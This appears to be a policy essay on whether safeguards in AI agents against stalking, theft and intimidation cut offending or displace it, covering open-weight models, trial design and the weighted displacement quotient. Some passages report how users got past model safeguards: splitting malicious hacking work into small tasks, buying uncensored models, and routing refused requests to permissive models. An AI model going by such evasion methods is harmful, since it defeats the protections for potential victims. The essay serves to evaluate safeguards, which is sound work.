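In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the shortest lag is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the other figure in that row is for Amazon's Ergo. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a similar index for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* reports a larger gap on private tests, which may mean that public tests overstate open models' abilities, perhaps because developers can prepare for them.

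These lags help only with steps that need the best models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) concludes that either kind of model is capable enough for tasks under eight hours. Nearly everything an agent would do in the stalking and intimidation scripts would take less time than that. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which an open model turned published security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. A months-long lag would protect people mainly against new and difficult crimes, and only until open models caught up.

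For casual offenders, the effort of switching probably matters more than the quality of the substitute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove an open model's safeguards, and describes highly motivated offenders as the greater concern. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that running and altering the largest open models takes expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced offenders.

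But offenders don't have to alter a model themselves if someone else already has. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes a growing supply of models without safeguards, some sold as commercial services, and classifies a quarter of 1,643 applications built on them as explicitly malicious. The effort required now discourages casual offenders, but that may not last, even if open models never catch up with closed ones. Acting against the sellers could keep some of that difficulty in place, much as the booter seizures did for a few weeks at a time.

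The older findings therefore seem to apply best to casual misuse of a popular agent, where a refusal may make the user give up. They apply least to a committed offender who still has a capable agent and meets an obstacle elsewhere. Both judgements rest on analogy, because nobody has yet followed blocked users to see which of them switched.

### Stalking, theft and intimidation

A refusal may stop a stalker who is acting on impulse, but a persistent one can search and write messages with an open model or by hand. Even a short interruption could be valuable. If a stalker loses six weeks while the victim moves house and changes accounts, his information about her may no longer be useful.

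A criminal who steals through a victim's own shopping agent can't replace that agent with a downloaded model, because the downloaded model has no access to the victim's money. The nearest substitute is another victim whose agent has weaker limits. Criminals who steal data for ransom are more like the ransomware groups because they have the skill and incentive to set up another model. Losing an account will probably delay them rather than stop them.

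Offenders who intimidate people can replace a way of sending messages more easily than a way of arranging visits. If police closed a marketplace that did nothing about jobs involving threats, its owner might copy the site within a day, as the booter owners did, but would then have to attract workers again in every city where offenders wanted someone visited. Ordinary freelance sites already have those workers, so they would also need to check for such jobs.

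## Measuring whether a safeguard reduced offending or moved it

Researchers could see booter customers move because they had records covering many services. A company that adds a safeguard to its AI agent usually has only its own records, and offenders who leave disappear from them. It therefore has to decide before launch what to measure and where else to look.

### Planning before launch

Suppose a messaging service limits how often an agent can write to somebody who hasn't replied. In the intimidation script, this limit acts on the follow-up step. The designer should write down the expected change, such as fewer people receiving a fourth unwanted message from the same sender. If that number doesn't fall, the safeguard has failed at the follow-up step, regardless of what happens to intimidation overall.

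The number of blocked messages, like a count of tracker alerts, is a poor outcome measure because it can fall when offenders have gone elsewhere. In a case Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, its model Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian hacking operation. The safeguards did less well when the same user split the work into smaller tasks, so anyone judging them by the refusal rate alone would have thought they had succeeded.

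It is better to measure what happens to victims. For theft, this could be the money they lost after refunds. For stalking, it could be unwanted contact by any route, including visits. For intimidation, it should include whether the victim gave in. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* recommends using several measures, such as fear, financial cost, severity and the number of crimes. An AI company has little of this information, so it would need a partner such as a victims' helpline.

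The designer should also list the likely substitutes before launch. The COPS Office's *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a US Justice Department guide for police, suggests asking how much offenders depend on the offence, whether they have the skills to switch to another, and whether they could get the same reward legally. For the message limit, the list might include new accounts, other messaging services, agents running on downloaded models, writing by hand and hiring a visitor. A list made afterwards is less reliable, because an analyst who searches enough categories will find one that rose by chance.

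Most evaluations of crime prevention track results for less than two years, according to the COPS Office, so they may miss delayed displacement like that after the alley gates. Weekly counts are useful at first, since attacks recovered within about six weeks of the largest booter seizures. The evaluator should then keep measuring through several model releases, because each one may make a substitute easier to use.

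### Choosing a comparison

A before-and-after comparison is easy to run, but it can't separate the safeguard's effect from the effects of a new model, a news story or the time of year. Adding a similar comparison group without the safeguard helps, as does a synthetic control like the one in the deepfake study.

In a staged release, the service introduces the limit in a few countries at a time and uses the countries that don't have it yet as the comparison group. Randomizing the order makes important differences between the first countries and the rest less likely. Companies often release features in stages anyway to check for faults, so this comparison may not delay protection for anyone.

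Randomised friction means giving a delay, a warning or an extra confirmation to accounts chosen at random. It normally provides the clearest evidence of cause and effect, but displacement can make the results misleading. Suppose two groups of accounts would each produce 100 incidents, but a delay on one group leads offenders responsible for 30 of its incidents to switch to accounts in the other. The delayed group then has 70 incidents and the other has 130, so the delay appears to cut incidents by 46 per cent even though the total is still 200. Randomising whole countries instead of accounts reduces this problem but leaves far fewer units to compare.

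Victim surveys can detect harm that no company's records contain, because a victim can describe what happened without knowing which tool the offender used. But they have to be very large. If 100 of 10,000 people report intimidation one year and 80 the next, the fall could easily be chance. Interviewing people who have already contacted a helpline is more efficient and can show what the offender did next. Interviewers must contact them safely, since an abuser may be reading their messages.

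Withholding a safeguard from some people to measure its effect is hard to justify when there is good reason to think it works. The potential victims often aren't the company's customers and haven't agreed to take part. One solution is to give everybody a basic level of protection and randomise only what goes beyond it, such as a delay of an hour or a day. No trial should withhold the response to an explicit threat to kill, and the evaluator should decide in advance what result would end the trial early.

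Giving an untested safeguard to everyone at once is also risky. It could provoke some stalkers into visiting their victims, and without a comparison group, the harm may go unnoticed.

### How much of the gain moved

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *The geographical movement of a crime*, discuss the weighted displacement quotient, which they had developed and which Guerette and Bowers used in their review. It compares three groups before and after the intervention. The treated group gets the safeguard, and the neighbouring group is where displaced offenders would most likely go. The control shows the general trend, so neither the safeguard nor the displaced offenders should affect it. If T, N and C are the counts for the treated, neighbouring and control groups, the quotient is

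(N after ÷ C after − N before ÷ C before) ÷ (T after ÷ C after − T before ÷ C before)

Suppose the message limit starts on one service in one country. A helpline there counts reports of harassment by agents on that service and on others. The control is the number of similar reports in a larger country without the limit.

| Hypothetical reports | Before | After | Ratio to control before | Ratio to control after | Change in ratio |
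|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated service | 200 | 120 | 0.200 | 0.120 | −0.080 |
| Other services (neighbouring) | 100 | 115 | 0.100 | 0.115 | +0.015 |
| Control country | 1,000 | 1,000 | | | |

The quotient is therefore

0.015 ÷ −0.080 = −0.19

The treated service had 80 fewer reports and the other services had 15 more, so displacement offset about a fifth of the gain and the net fall was 65. If reports in the control country had risen to 1,100, most of the increase on other services would look like part of a general trend, and the quotient would be only −0.05.

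When the treated group has improved, a quotient above 0 means the neighbouring group improved too, which is consistent with diffusion of benefits. Between 0 and −1, an increase elsewhere offsets part of the gain but leaves a net benefit. At −1 the increase cancels the gain, and below −1 it exceeds the gain. In the example, the quotient would be 0.25 if reports about other services had fallen to 80, and −1.25 if they had risen to 200.

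The COPS Office guide describes a case from Lancashire in England. Crime in a neighbourhood fell from 207 offences to 110 after policing, better lighting and youth work. It fell from 178 to 157 in the surrounding area and rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. The guide gives the quotient as 0.41, but its own figures produce 0.26. Either value suggests some diffusion of benefits, and the guide estimates that the project prevented 131 crimes in total.

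The quotient is meaningful only if the treated group improved. Otherwise, the calculation divides by a number that is close to zero or has the wrong sign. *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*, by Ratcliffe and Breen, evaluated seven weeks of extra police patrols in Camden, New Jersey. During the patrols, violent crime fell by 54 per cent in the surrounding area, and rose in the patrolled area about as much as in the rest of the city. The change in the denominator was therefore only 0.001, which produced a quotient of −108.5 that could be mistaken for catastrophic displacement.

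A quotient of more ordinary size can also mislead. The quotient for vehicle crime during the same patrols was 2.3, which Ratcliffe and Breen interpreted as diffusion greater than the direct benefit. But vehicle crime had fallen by 5 per cent in the patrolled area and 2 per cent around it, compared with 44 per cent in the rest of the city. The quotient was positive because both areas had done worse than the control, which made its numerator and denominator positive.

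The COPS Office therefore advises police not to analyse displacement if the targeted area hasn't improved. This advice is right for calculating the quotient, but an evaluator of an AI safeguard should still look for harm elsewhere, because a message limit that fails to reduce messages might still anger somebody enough to visit the recipient.

The quotient also comes without a margin of error. If reports arrive independently, the difference between counts of 100 and 115 typically varies by chance by about

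√(100 + 115) ≈ 15

So the whole increase in the example might be due to chance. The plausible range for the quotient runs from about 0.17 to −0.55, even before allowing for chance in the other counts. One persistent offender can also generate many reports, which makes the true range wider. *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement*, which uses a policing experiment in Minneapolis as its example, argues that conventional studies are poor at detecting displacement, partly because researchers design them to detect the main effect. In the message-limit example, the main effect is 80 reports and the displacement is 15, so a study large enough to detect the main effect may be much too small to detect the displacement.

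### What counts as a neighbour

For police, the neighbouring group is usually the surrounding streets. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing explains that it can also be another transport system, another group of shops, or other targets, tactics or times. For AI agents, evaluators can use the crime script to identify the neighbouring group.

| Where offenders may go | Possible neighbouring group | Source of the counts |
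|---|---|---|
| Other accounts | New accounts that share a device or payment card with a banned one | The developer |
| Other models | The same offence committed with another company's agent or an older model | Several developers |
| Other tools | Messages written by hand or sent with ordinary software | Helplines, police |
| Other steps in the script | Visits to victims after a limit on messages | Victim interviews |

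Offenders must have a plausible reason to move to the neighbouring group. The group must also be small enough for the move to show in its count, since 15 extra reports would be hard to detect among 20,000 reports of online harassment of every kind. Nothing else should affect its count at the same time. If another messaging service introduces its own limit in the same month, the neighbouring count may fall even though offenders have moved there.

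Finding a control group is harder online, because offenders can reach almost any service from anywhere. If some of them move into the control group, recorded offences there rise, and the evaluator overestimates the safeguard's success and misses the displacement. Similar offences in another country are a reasonable control for stalking, because stalkers seldom switch to a stranger, but a poor one for theft.

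### Counts that mislead

Recorded drug crime rose by 81 per cent in the patrolled part of Camden during the operation, then fell to a third of its original level. Ratcliffe and Breen think the increase was to be expected, because police record most drug crime by detecting it themselves, and more officers detect more of it. A new monitor for AI misuse can also increase recorded misuse by detecting more of it. To separate changes in detection from changes in offending, a developer could keep running the old monitor alongside the new one and compare only what the old one flags. A button that makes reporting easier will also raise the number of reports, so the service should introduce it well before the safeguard it wants to evaluate.

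Missing data cause the opposite error. Suppose that 40 more incidents in the example came from agents on downloaded models, which no AI company can monitor, and that the helpline didn't recognise the messages as automated. The measured quotient would still be −0.19, but the true one would be −0.69. An evaluator who can't count such incidents can still calculate how many would cancel the gain, in this case 65, and judge whether that number is plausible. Counting every unwanted message, whether a person or an agent wrote it, would be better.

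A safeguard can also reduce the number of incidents but increase the total harm. Suppose the 15 additional incidents were visits to people's homes and victims consider one visit as bad as ten messages. The harm from messages falls by 80 units and the harm from visits rises by 150, so total harm increases even though the quotient looks respectable. With these counts, this happens whenever a visit is more than about 5.3 times as harmful as a message. *Amending the WDD test to incorporate harm weights* (Wheeler, 2020) applies weights of this kind to a related test for police interventions. The weights are partly a value judgement, so the evaluator should ask victims about them before seeing the results and publish the unweighted counts too.

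### What developers' misuse reports disclose

Anthropic's reports include a case in which blocked offenders were displaced to other accounts and other models. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, but the operator was back within days. The platform also used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse, and its developers wrote a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. Anthropic doesn't assert that the scientists meant any harm.

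Users who move to get around a safeguard can also end up with weaker tools. Anthropic describes a researcher planning risky work on bird flu who used only its weakest models because its safeguards block such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic judged that these models gave limited help. In another case, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. Banning the consultant ended Claude's help with the engineering, but the system ran on local models and kept working.

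These cases can't show how common such movement is. The company chose the most notable ones for its 2026 report, and Anthropic (2025) likewise presented several examples of misuse rather than a full count. In these cases, investigators also learned what the offender did next, which a company often can't learn from its own logs.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides the closest thing to a statistical series. It analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking in the year to March 2026. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. The paper acknowledges that better detection may have contributed. Displacement could have too, because if safeguards drove casual offenders to other models, the share would rise even if nobody's behaviour had become more dangerous.

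Guru and colleagues included only banned accounts with enough detail to classify, so the 832 accounts are not a complete count or a random sample. The data also cover only what people did with Claude. The people behind just 54 of the accounts used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. The others may have stopped before that step, done it by hand or used another model.

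For influence operations, Anthropic tries to measure an outcome by using a six-category scale to rate how far the material spread. It relies on public reporting and data from other platforms because it can't observe an operation itself once it goes live. One network published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites but attracted little genuine attention. This finding is more informative than a count of banned accounts, but without a comparison it doesn't show whether the ban limited the network's reach or the articles would have failed anyway.

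An outsider therefore can't estimate a rate of displacement from these reports. Calculating the quotient requires counts from before and after a safeguard with a known start date, for treated, neighbouring and control groups, and detection has to stay constant throughout. A developer could publish its own counts without naming anyone, along with the share of banned operators who return and how long they take. The neighbouring counts would have to come from other developers and from victims' organisations.

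### When to revise or withdraw a safeguard

The people running a safeguard have an interest in calling it a success, so they should agree before launch on which results would make them change it.

| Sign | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| Victims report visits, new threats or other escalation | Check the cases at once, even if there are only a few, and suspend the safeguard if it seems to be the cause |
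| The treated group hasn't improved by the agreed date | Fix any fault in how the safeguard operates, or withdraw it |
| The quotient is below −1, or the total harm has risen | Extend protection to the substitute, or withdraw the safeguard |
| An early gain fades | Find out what offenders now use and protect a step with poorer substitutes |
| Honest users lose access to something they need | Narrow the safeguard, or replace refusal with a delay or warning |

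The first sign doesn't need to be statistically significant to justify an investigation. Two victims who describe the same pattern of escalation are reason enough, although they are weak evidence about an average. The last sign can justify withdrawing the safeguard even if offending has fallen. The COPS Office accepts that a project may reduce crime by more than it displaces and still not be worth its costs, and it leaves that judgement to the people running the project. For a safeguard against stalking, that judgement should include the harm to every victim it locks out of an account or turns away from help.

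The safest way to withdraw a safeguard is in stages, as with a launch, while continuing to count reports. If reports rise where the message limit has ended and stay level where it remains, the limit was probably preventing some offending and should be restored. If reports don't rise, the limit may have been useless, though offenders who have settled on another service could take months to return.
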